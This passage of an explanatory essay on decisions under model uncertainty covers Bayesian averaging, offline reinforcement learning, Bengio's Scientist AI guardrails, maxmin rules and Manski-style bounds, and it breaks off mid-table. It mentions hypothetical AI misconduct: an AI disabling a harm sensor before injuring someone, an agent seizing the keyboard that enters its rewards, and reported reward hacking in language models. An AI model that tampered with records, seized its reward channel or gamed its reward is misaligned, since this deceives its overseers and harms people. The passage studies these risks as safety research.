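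In Maze and Heist, the researchers also trained policies separately and mixed them afterwards. This did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, as expected, because averaging actions is different from averaging payoffs. The theory does not explain all of the improvement. Performance fell when they combined LEEP's policies by a plain average instead of taking the highest probabilities, although their theorem permits either method. They also acknowledge that four samples only crudely approximate a posterior.

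### Later work on learning from fixed data

The idea has had most influence on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out until someone puts it to use. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, extended the analysis to this setting. One of their examples is a driver whose records cover main roads well and a shorter side street poorly. A cautious policy always takes the main road. An adaptive policy starts down the side street and turns back if conditions are bad. They prove that the best policy generally has to adapt in this way, and that it needs only two inputs, the current state and a set of weights that show how the probability of each environment has changed since the episode began:

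b(M) = P(M | history, D) / P(M | D)

Later papers, including *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025), adopt this framework, which requires the environment to stay fixed within an episode. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses a broader objective that draws a new model at each step, and notes that it reduces to the Bayes-optimal one if the draw is held for the whole episode. Changing the model at every step repeats the mistake of treating each of the thousand patients as a fresh draw. What the agent has just seen then reveals nothing about what comes next, so it has no reason to adapt.

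Exact solutions remain impractical because, as *EUBRL* (2025) explains, the agent has to plan over every combination of a state and a belief about the environment, and recalculate its belief whenever it encounters a new state. Most offline algorithms avoid the problem by penalising actions that the records don't cover. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, asked whether the penalty is necessary. They began with a two-armed gambling machine whose records cover only the first arm, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, an agent never tries the second arm. The Bayesian agent tries it briefly and then commits to the better arm, so it loses a little when the second arm is worse and gains a lot when it is better.

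For harder tasks, their algorithm, NEUBAY, builds an ensemble of world models, treats each as equally probable, and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across them. Without a penalty, such agents tend to overestimate the value of untried actions. The estimated value of an action is the sum of the rewards over the simulated steps and a guess about everything afterwards, and most of the overestimation comes from the guess. Longer simulations reduce the guess's share of the estimate. If each step discounts the future by 1%, the guess keeps about 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only about 8% after 256. NEUBAY often simulates 64 to 512 steps, and it stops early where the models disagree too much.

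Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading cautious algorithms and achieved the best results yet on seven. In the realistic tasks, it did best when the data came from poor policies, or from mediocre ones with moderately broad coverage. One would expect averaging to help there, since an untried action is most likely to be an improvement when the recorded decisions were bad. When the data already show good behaviour, exploring has a downside and offers little gain.

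### The Scientist AI proposal

In these studies the agent itself acts on the average. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes an AI that calculates the average and leaves the acting to others. This "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the data, and its prior, like Solomonoff's, favours shorter theories. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the project, which now belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

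Their main argument for averaging is safety. Suppose that two theories explain the data equally well, but only one predicts that an action will cause harm. Ordinary training gives a network the same score whether it divides its belief between the theories or puts it all on the one that predicts no harm, so the network may become confident without good reason. A network trained to match the posterior has to give weight to both. A guardrail can then use the resulting probability of harm to block any action that exceeds a set limit, including actions proposed by other AI systems.

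Such a guardrail is stricter than the expected-value rule. Dose 8 has a 10% chance of being toxic, so a limit of 1% would block it, even though its average payoff is higher than dose 5's. Like the average, though, the guardrail depends on the prior. If the agent had started with a probability of 0.001 for model B, the guardrail would have allowed dose 8 given the same records.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language for describing theories is an important open question. They also note that researchers had applied the available methods for sampling theories from a posterior only to short theories in narrow fields.

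### The 2026 safety case

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a formal argument for one component, the Predictor. The Predictor takes a statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", and returns a probability that it is true. Its target is the posterior over causal models. Each model is a program that assigns every variable its causes and a mechanism.

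Much of the training data would come from human text, which contains false claims. The design therefore records most text as an event, "this source claimed X", and treats the truth of X as an unknown that the Predictor estimates. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with statements that the Earth is flat. A network trained to imitate text would start to repeat these statements, while the Predictor would learn more about the people who make them.

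No computer can sum over every causal model, so a second network, the Explainer, generates a few hypotheses relevant to a question. The Predictor estimates their probabilities, and the system averages over the results. A hazard that appears only in hypotheses the Explainer rarely generates could be missing from this average.

The paper defines epistemic caution by comparing the Predictor with the exact posterior. For a chosen margin ρ, the Predictor fails on a question in either of two cases:

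- its probability is above 1 − ρ/2 while the posterior is below 1 − ρ
- its probability is below ρ/2 while the posterior is above ρ

With ρ = 0.05, a Predictor that gave toxicity at dose 8 a 2% chance would fail, because the posterior is 10%. An answer of 4% would pass. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every margin, the share of questions it fails approaches zero as training continues.

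The proof that it has this property is short because the paper assumes the difficult part, which is that gaps of any fixed size between the Predictor and the posterior become vanishingly rare with training. Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2, so failures become vanishingly rare too. Nobody has yet shown that the assumption holds for a real network. The guarantee also limits only the share of questions on which the Predictor fails, so it may remain overconfident about rare ones, which could easily include a question about a dose that nobody has tried.

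Caution in this sense means agreement with the posterior, and two further requirements connect the posterior to the truth. The first is that at least one candidate model is correct. To support this, Bengio and colleagues allow models of any length in natural language, mathematics and code, which should be able to express any known scientific theory. The second is that the data are informative, meaning that as they accumulate, they come to contain all the information about the causal model that the observable variables could provide. But a variable counts as observable only if the data collection might record it or the records imply it. If the clinic will never give more than dose 5, its records can fully meet the second requirement and still leave the odds between models A and B at 9 to 1.

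### What the safety theorem proves

The paper's main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a Predictor with goals of its own. To prevent this, the training process never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail also withholds any answer that the Predictor expects to raise the risk of a specified harm too far. The theorem counts a Predictor as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, using it would raise the odds of the harm beyond a set limit. It states that at every stage of training

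P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, serious harm would require a mental health chatbot's guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They offer this figure only as an illustration, and mistakes with a common cause would not be independent. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. The theorem follows from simple algebra once C exists, but it does not give a value for R or C.

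The theorem measures danger by the posterior, which is its most important limit for an agent with several surviving models. If the posterior underestimates a hazard because the data never covered it, a Predictor that accurately reports that low probability still counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, deliberate misuse, and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. Because small risks can add up over many answers, they must also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable.

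The paper specifies what converting text into attributed claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Researchers still have to check whether the Predictor treats "X is true" differently from "someone said X", and whether its answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. To test the claim about R, the paper suggests training many Predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim, but the test cannot prove it. Future work also includes finding an efficient way to approximate the posterior, with reliable estimates of the remaining error.

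## Acting on the worst plausible model

The averaging agent chose dose 8 because of a prior that it could not test against its records. An agent that distrusts such a prior can ignore probabilities and choose the action with the best worst-case outcome, a rule called maxmin. The worst outcome is 5 for dose 5 and −20 for dose 8, so this agent chooses dose 5. It would make the same choice no matter how large the benefit of dose 8 was under model A.

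This rule is most justified when one possible error is irreversible. If model A is true, a patient on dose 5 misses 3 units of benefit but can move to a higher dose next week. A patient on dose 8 may not recover if model B is true. Averaging can allow for this by giving the poisoning a very low payoff, but the answer then depends on a huge loss multiplied by a small probability that nobody can check.

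An agent using maxmin also refuses the test. If it takes the test and model B is true, it ends up with 4, compared with 5 if it had given dose 5 without testing. It would refuse however little the test subtracted from its payoff, because under model B the test only confirms the dose it would have given anyway. Having more patients doesn't change this. With a thousand patients, testing first yields at worst 4,999 and giving everyone dose 5 yields 5,000, so the agent forgoes a possible gain of 2,999 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

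The rule also depends heavily on which models count. Dose 5 looks safe only because the agent considers two models. A model in the style of Goodman's grue, under which dose 5 becomes lethal tomorrow, fits the records equally well. If the agent includes enough models like this, every dose has a terrible worst outcome and the rule no longer helps the agent choose. Somebody has to decide which models are plausible enough to include, usually by their probabilities.

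### Ellsberg's urns

The standard defence of averaging comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 set out axioms for rational choice. Anyone who obeys them acts as if they were maximising expected payoff under a single set of probabilities, even if they never consciously assign any. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes situations in which many reasonable people do not want to obey the axioms.

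In one of Daniel Ellsberg's examples, the first of two urns holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. A person chooses an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer the first urn for either colour. No probabilities fit these choices. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red must think that red has less than a 50% chance in the second urn. The same is true of black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

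Ellsberg regarded such choices as deliberate and orderly. Savage was among the theorists who made them when Ellsberg asked. A minority preferred the unknown urn, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable. His examples therefore show that people treat unknown chances differently from known ones, but not that everyone should avoid unknown chances.

### A set of priors instead of one

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned the preference for the first urn into an exact rule. The agent has a set C of priors instead of a single one. It calculates the expected payoff of each action under every prior in the set, and judges the action by the lowest result:

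value(action) = min over P in C of Σ payoff(action, M) × P(M)

Suppose a person thinks the chance of drawing red from the second urn could be anything from 40% to 60%. A bet on either colour from that urn is worth $40 under the least favourable prior, while a bet on the first urn is worth $50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences follow this rule, for some set C and some scale of payoffs, exactly when they satisfy five conditions. Three are familiar from ordinary expected-value theory: the person can rank all the options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every state of the world ranks at least as high. The fourth, certainty-independence, is that combining each of two options with the same guaranteed outcome does not change their order. Savage's approach requires the order to stay the same when both are combined with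 any third option, which is a stronger condition.

The fifth condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a person who likes two options equally must like a mixture of them at least as much as either. With the second urn, the person could hedge by tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black. The chance of winning is then 50% whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50, although each bet alone is worth $40.

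The theorem supports the form of the rule but does not determine which priors belong in the set. In the dose example, suppose the agent allows any probability for model A from 0.7 to 0.95. The lowest expected payoffs are then 5 for dose 5, −0.4 for dose 8 and 6.1 for the test, so the agent runs the test. It would refuse only if its set included probabilities for model A below one third. An agent using pure maxmin refuses because its set includes a probability of 1 for model B, which is more pessimistic than the evidence requires.

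### Minimax regret

Savage suggested another rule for choosing without probabilities, called minimax regret. The regret of an action under a model is how much worse it does than the best action under that model. The rule is to choose the action whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

| Action | Regret if A is true | Regret if B is true | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take dose 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
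| Take dose 8 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Test, then take the better dose | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent therefore runs the test. Minimax regret counts a missed benefit as a loss, so unlike maxmin, it includes the 3 units the agent would miss by choosing dose 5 if model A is correct.

A weakness of minimax regret is that an action's regret depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the agent cannot test, so it prefers dose 5, whose largest regret is 3, to dose 8, whose largest regret is 25. Now add a dose of 12 that would yield 31 under model A and −100 under model B. The largest regret of dose 5 rises to 26, because dose 12 yields 26 more under model A. The largest regret of dose 8 is still 25, and that of dose 12 is 105. The agent therefore switches from dose 5 to dose 8 because of an option it rejects. Maxmin does not have this problem, since adding an action does not change the worst outcomes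 of the others. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that their theorem supports maxmin, which the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed for such decisions, and not minimax regret.

### Changing plans and refusing free information

An agent with a set of priors can also contradict its own plans. Another of Ellsberg's urns contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Each bet pays $100 if it wins. For an agent that allows every possible proportion, the lowest expected values are:

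| Bet | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|
| Red | $33 |
| Black | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $33 |
| Black or yellow | $67 |

The agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, but it also prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The only difference between the two pairs is that both bets in the second pair also pay if the ball is yellow. These preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two options should not depend on cases where both have the same result.

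Suppose the agent is about to choose "black or yellow", and someone offers to say first whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, the agent updates every prior in its set separately, which is the standard method according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. The chance of red then lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3, so the agent switches to red. Listening therefore leaves it with "red or yellow", which it values at $33 in advance, instead of "black or yellow", which it values at $67. The agent would pay up to about $33 to avoid hearing free and relevant information.

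Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, regard this as a serious objection to treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. They argue that agents who choose this way avoid information and let sunk costs affect their decisions, which most economists would consider absurd. Avoiding information also conflicts with the rule that one should always delay a final decision if one can first learn the result of a relevant experiment at no cost, which Pedersen and Wheeler call Good's Principle in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that refusing information reflects trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are uncertain. In the urn example, staying ignorant is a form of commitment, because it prevents the agent from abandoning the bet it values more.

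The problem extends beyond maxmin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) cites a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility will be either inconsistent over time or non-consequentialist, meaning that their choices depend on more than the consequences still open to them. A designer can avoid the inconsistency by having a machine choose a complete policy in advance and keep to it. The machine would then bet on black after learning that the ball is not yellow, even though its updated beliefs favour red. This is odd but less harmful than paying to remain ignorant.

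### A bound on the risk of harm

The guardrail in the Scientist AI proposal blocks an action when the averaged probability of harm is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had earlier looked for a bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, which is unknown. Suppose several theories fit the data equally well and one of them is true. If most of the others predict little harm, averaging can miss a real danger. The highest probability of harm under any of the theories can never be lower than the true one, because the true theory is among them. In practice some theories are far more plausible than others, so the guardrail also has to take account of their posterior probabilities.

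The first result is for independent observations that all come from the same distribution. For each proposed action, the guardrail finds the cautious but plausible theory, the one that maximises

P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Bengio and colleagues consider the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. They prove that after enough observations, this theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's. As data accumulate, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior, so another theory can have a higher product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm. The result does not give the number of observations needed.

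It also assumes that all the theories make different predictions about the data, which allows the true theory to overtake the others. This assumption fails for models A and B. Suppose model A gives dose 8 a 5% chance of serious harm and model B gives it 40%. Multiplying each model's weight by its predicted risk gives 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for A and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for B, so the guardrail selects A and reports a risk of 5%. If B is true, the real risk is eight times as high, and collecting more low-dose records will not correct the error.

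The second result needs neither independent data nor distinct theories. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a set of them, with a number α between 0 and 1 that controls its size. It keeps the nth theory if

P(theory n | data) ≥ α × (total posterior of theories 1 to n)

The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives. In the dose example, the set always includes A, and it includes B if α is at most 0.1. If B is in the set, the guardrail reports 40%.

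The designers choose an acceptable probability of failure, δ. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the set. As long as it does, the highest risk estimate from any theory in the set is at least as high as the true risk.

The proof uses the fact that evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior does not rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the true theory ever drops below a twentieth of its prior. While its posterior stays above that level, it also exceeds α, and the theory stays in the set because the total on the right-hand side is never more than 1.

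The guarantee covers exact ties, but the designers have to guess how small the true theory's prior might be. If model B is true, with a prior of 0.1, then δ = 0.05 requires an α below 0.005. If the truth is one of a million equally probable theories, α must be below 0.00000005. With an α that small, the set may contain many theories that predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and acknowledge that some simple theories of this kind may survive any amount of data.

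### The exploding bandit

The experiment tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that can be on or off, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features raise an arm's average reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts by treating them all as equally probable. The rewards also vary at random, and if a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

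An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. Before each pull, a guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated risk of explosion is above a set limit, and if it blocks all ten, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four ways of estimating the risk.

| Source of the risk estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| The true theory, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost no explosions with a strict limit, but many with a limit of 10% |
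| The average over all theories | No explosions with a strict limit, but frequent ones with a looser limit |
| The cautious but plausible theory | Very cautious, similar to the kept set with a small α |
| The highest risk in the kept set | Frequent explosions with α near 1; with α near 0, it blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward |

Knowing the risk exactly does not help if the limit is too loose. If the limit allowed pulls that each had a 10% risk of an explosion, an agent that kept playing would have a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 pulls.

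At intermediate values of α, the worst-case guardrail did about as well as the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. At large values, it usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem's guarantee applies only when α is below about 0.001, and an α that small makes the guardrail block almost everything.

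The experiment is also easier than the dose problem in that its arms share features, so each reward gives the agent evidence about arms it has not tried.

### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

Bengio and colleagues describe two theories that are tied in the same way as A and B. The variable "harm" means that harm has occurred in the first theory, and that someone or something has recorded harm in the second. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the data doesn't change their relative odds from the prior.

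If the recording process fails, the data will favour the wrong theory. Suppose an AI system disables a sensor and then injures someone. The record shows no harm, as the second theory predicts, so the first theory loses probability, perhaps a great deal, even though it describes what the designers care about. Careful record-keeping beforehand does not prevent this.

A guardrail with a small enough α will very probably keep both theories in its set until the first failure. If tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. An averaging guardrail would block it only if its prior gave the first theory enough weight.

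### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might limit excessive caution, an idea from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent in that paper ranks its world models by posterior probability and adds them to a set, most probable first, until the set holds more than a fraction β of the total. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any model in the set, and follows the policy for which this is highest. In the dose example, an agent with β = 0.8 keeps only model A and gives dose 8, while an agent with β = 0.95 also keeps model B and gives dose 5.

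Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. Before each action, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate exceeds its pessimistic estimate of how well it would do itself by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero.

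Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, consider a variant of the true world model that is identical until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. The variant is built like Goodman's grue, and no data can count against it before E occurs. As long as it remains among the models the agent keeps, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will then do something else or ask the mentor. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

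(1 − β) / (prior probability of the variant)

The designers do not need to know what E is or be able to describe it. The agent's set of models only has to be rich enough to contain the variant. If the designers trust the mentor never to cause a certain kind of catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause it either, because the data can never rule out the variant.

The protection applies equally to good events, so the agent would be as reluctant to cause the first cure of a disease as the first disaster. If nobody has given dose 8, the agent leaves the first attempt to the mentor. When the mentor gives that dose and rewards continue, the agent rules out the variant that predicted disaster. β may also need to be very close to 1. If the variant has a prior of one in a million, limiting the risk to 5% requires a β of at least 0.99999995. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments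 by Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

They also show that pessimism differs from imitation. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, whatever its β. For complex environments, they give only informal reasons to expect the agent to outperform a human mentor. The agent is also practical to compute only with very simple sets of models, and the theorems assume that the true model is in the set.

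Cohen and Hutter's paper gives an informal example, which they stress is not a proof, of when refusing to experiment is an advantage. Suppose people in an office type in the agent's rewards. In one model, reward is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard, and in another, it is how satisfied the operators are. An averaging agent might seize the keyboard to learn which model is true, because the answer would be valuable. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would expect little reward from this in the worst case, since the operators would be unhappy. A maxmin agent's reluctance to experiment looked foolish in the dose example, but it protects people here because the experiment itself would do the damage.

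### Penalising disagreement in offline learning

In practice, pessimism is most common in offline reinforcement learning. Ni and colleagues, whose NEUBAY algorithm does without it, describe most offline methods as forms of the worst-case rule, either strict or softened. Algorithms that learn a world model usually train an ensemble of them and subtract a penalty where the models disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

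r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here r is the reward that the world model predicts for action a in state s, u measures the disagreement, and λ sets the degree of caution. MOPO, an influential 2020 algorithm, works this way. A related method, MOReL, treats states with too much disagreement as forbidden.

Suppose an ensemble for the dose example has ten members, nine like model A and one like model B. Their average prediction for dose 8 is 5.2, with a standard deviation of 8.4. All ten members predict 5 for dose 5, so it has no penalty. Any λ above about 0.024 therefore makes the agent prefer dose 5. If all ten members resembled model A, the penalty for dose 8 would also be zero and the agent would give dose 8.

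Ni and colleagues measured the effect of caution by adding penalties of different sizes to their algorithm and changing nothing else. Higher scores are better.

| Tasks | No penalty | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and running (D4RL) | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Simulated walking and running (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects | 42.2 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
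| Finding a way through a maze | 43.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties lowered the average score on every group of tasks but greatly improved the score on some individual tasks. On one set of records for a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Pessimism also remains competitive overall. The best cautious algorithm averaged 83.6 to NEUBAY's 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, and 73.3 to 64.7 on the NeoRL ones. In the mazes it scored 64.9 to NEUBAY's 28.8. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY made it worse there, however, so something besides the penalty must also contribute to the cautious algorithm's lead. NEUBAY was weakest on records of fairly good behaviour that covered few alternatives, where it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets. Such narrow records also give the world model less to learn from.

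Recent work varies the level of caution, since no single level suits every situation. *UNIQ* (2026) adjusts it from state to state. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that penalties need careful tuning and may restrict exploration when the agent later learns from experience. Its algorithm, HiP3, therefore trains several policies with different levels of pessimism and chooses among them according to the state.

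*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that in language models trained for reasoning, more conservative offline training can increase reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The paper traces this failure to outputs unlike those in the training data. The finding calls into question what designers often assume, that a policy that stays close to its original behaviour will be safer when training resumes online.

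## Claiming only what every surviving model agrees on

Averaging and the worst-case rule both use a set of models to choose an action. A system that advises a doctor or a scientist can also report where the models agree and where they differ. In the dose example, it would report that the models agree on a net benefit of 5 for dose 5 but differ on dose 8, where the net benefit is either 8 or −20. Econometricians, who develop statistical methods for economics, have worked out how to produce such reports from incomplete data.

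### Bounds when some outcomes are missing

Suppose a hospital knows the outcomes of 70% of its patients, and 60% of those patients recovered. The other 30% never came back. If none of the missing patients recovered, the overall recovery rate is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. If all of them did, it is 42% + 30% = 72%. The true rate must lie between these two figures, whatever happened to the missing patients.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives the general form of this calculation, which he introduced in 1989:

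P(recovered) = P(recovered | known) × P(known) + P(recovered | missing) × P(missing)

The records give every term except P(recovered | missing), which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is therefore as wide as the share of missing patients, here 30 percentage points. Data from a larger hospital could make the two end points more precise, but they would stay 30 points apart as long as 30% of patients went missing. The range still shows that the recovery rate is above 40%, whatever happened to the missing patients, but not whether it is above 50%.

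The same method works for treatments, because a patient's outcome under the treatment they did not receive is always missing. In the clinic example, the doctor treated half the patients, and all of them recovered while none of the others did. If the doctor had treated everybody, between 50% (the constitution model's prediction) and 100% (the drug model's prediction) would have recovered. If the doctor had treated nobody, between 0% and 50% would have recovered. So in every compatible model, treating everybody produces at least as many recoveries as treating nobody, even though the records don't show whether the drug works.

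### Narrowing the range with assumptions

Analysts often get a single figure by assuming that the missing patients resemble the others, which here gives 60%. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. Patients may stay away because they feel well or because they have died. A weaker assumption, that the missing patients recovered no more often than the others, narrows the range to 42–60%. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, which says that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

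Some assumptions let us narrow the range by combining several sources. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians are consistent with survival chances of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all three treat patients with the same chance of survival, that chance must lie in every range, so it is between 50% and 60%. The first clinician's range is the narrowest, but removing it would not change this result. If the third range had been 65–100%, it would not have overlapped with the second, and the assumption would have been false.

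Critics usually complain that the ranges are too wide. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similarly cautious way to account for people who don't answer surveys, but Cochran later judged the resulting margins of error too large to be useful. Manski replies that in such cases researchers should accept that they can't draw the conclusion they wanted. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions, and thinks researchers make them because science and the public reward strong, simple findings.

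For the same reason, Manski objects to Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that the choice among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well must be partly arbitrary. Manski points out that Friedman never explained why a scientist has to choose one. He also knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Solomonoff's prior does not provide one, because it has that belief built in.

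Averaging can hide the same problem. Several dozen groups run their own climate models, and nobody has found a way to identify the best one from past climate data. Researchers usually combine the models into a single projection, partly because its error is smaller than the models' average error. Manski notes that algebra alone may explain this. If the true warming is 3 degrees and two models predict 4 and 6, their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The mean prediction of 5 degrees has a squared error of 4, although both models are too high and the mean is less accurate than the better model. He and his colleagues recommend giving policymakers the forecasts of all the credible models and choosing a policy by minimax regret.

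### Why a single answer can fail

McCormick applies this approach to the explanations that machine learning systems produce. If all the mechanisms compatible with the data give the same answer to a question, a system can state that answer. McCormick proves that if their answers differ, any rule for picking one has a worst-case error rate of at least one half.

The proof needs only two compatible mechanisms that imply different answers, such as "dose 8 helps" and "dose 8 harms". Both mechanisms generate the same data with the same probabilities, so the rule has the same chance of returning each answer whichever mechanism is true. Let p₁ be the probability that it returns "helps" and p₂ the probability that it returns "harms". It can't return both, so p₁ + p₂ is at most 1. Its error rate is 1 − p₁ if the first mechanism is true and 1 − p₂ if the second is. These rates add up to at least 1,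 so at least one of them must be at least one half. The argument holds for any number of patients.

Tossing a coin between the two answers gives a worst-case error rate of exactly one half, so the bound cannot be improved. An averaging agent can reasonably minimize its expected error instead. If it assigns model A a probability of 0.9, it would answer "helps" with an expected error rate of 10%. That 10% comes entirely from its prior, so readers who don't share the prior need to see the other answer.

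### Narrative collapse

McCormick argues that language models make this problem worse. He uses the term "narrative collapse" for a system replacing a set of compatible mechanisms with a single story, a ranked list of causes or a polished summary that readers will take as better supported than it is. Scientists do this too, but language models do it quickly and on a large scale. Conversation adds to the problem because once a model has given an explanation, it may keep arguing for it and elaborating it in later replies instead of reconsidering the alternatives.

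A system needs to do more than list possible causes. If it names both the drug and the patients' constitution as factors in the clinic's recoveries, the reader also needs to know that either could explain all the recoveries by itself, that the two explanations have different implications for treating everybody, and that a randomised trial would distinguish between them.

McCormick leaves it to experiments to determine how often narrative collapse happens. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse data, gives a small example. It posed a causal question that the data could not answer four times, changing only the story. The language model Kimi correctly reported each time that the question was unidentifiable. Another model, Qwen, did so for three stories but called the question identifiable in the fourth. On another problem, both models made the opposite error in two of the stories,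 declining to give an estimate when they should have given one.

### Sixty networks and the pea plants

McCormick used Mendel's peas to show how better data can reduce disagreement. He trained 60 small neural networks, differing only in their random numbers, to predict the shape and colour of offspring from those of the parents. In the first condition, he trained them only on offspring of hybrid plants crossed with each other, the cross for which Mendel's rule and the weighted coins both give 9:3:3:1. He then tested them on a round yellow hybrid crossed with a wrinkled green plant. In the second condition, the data recorded the type of cross and included three more types, with 1,200 offspring for each.

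He measured disagreement by adding up the differences between each network's four probabilities and the average across networks, then averaging those totals over all the networks. A score of 0.095 means that, compared with the average, a typical network shifts just under 5 percentage points of probability from some types of seed to others.

| Networks compared | Hybrid crosses only | Cross recorded, further crosses added |
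|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.189 | 0.095 |
| Those close to the best test score | 0.095 | 0.029 |

The second row matters more, because these networks all predict about equally well and an ordinary test would give little reason to prefer one. With the better data, their average prediction for each type of seed was also 24% to 26%, close to Mendel's correct prediction of 25%.

One of the crosses added in the second condition was the one McCormick asked about, so those networks had seen examples of the answer. The comparison therefore can't show how much recording the type of cross would help by itself. The first condition is more informative. Its near-best networks predicted almost 50% round yellow seeds on average, when the correct figure is 25%. This error is several times larger than their disagreement with one another, so anyone who took the spread of their predictions as the range of compatible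 answers would have excluded the correct figure.

### Mechanism cards and multiplicity statements

McCormick proposes that anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should attach a mechanism card. The card states what they assume about the mechanism and about the measurements, what these assumptions identify, and at least one result that would refute the claim. A card for model A might read:

| Entry | Content |
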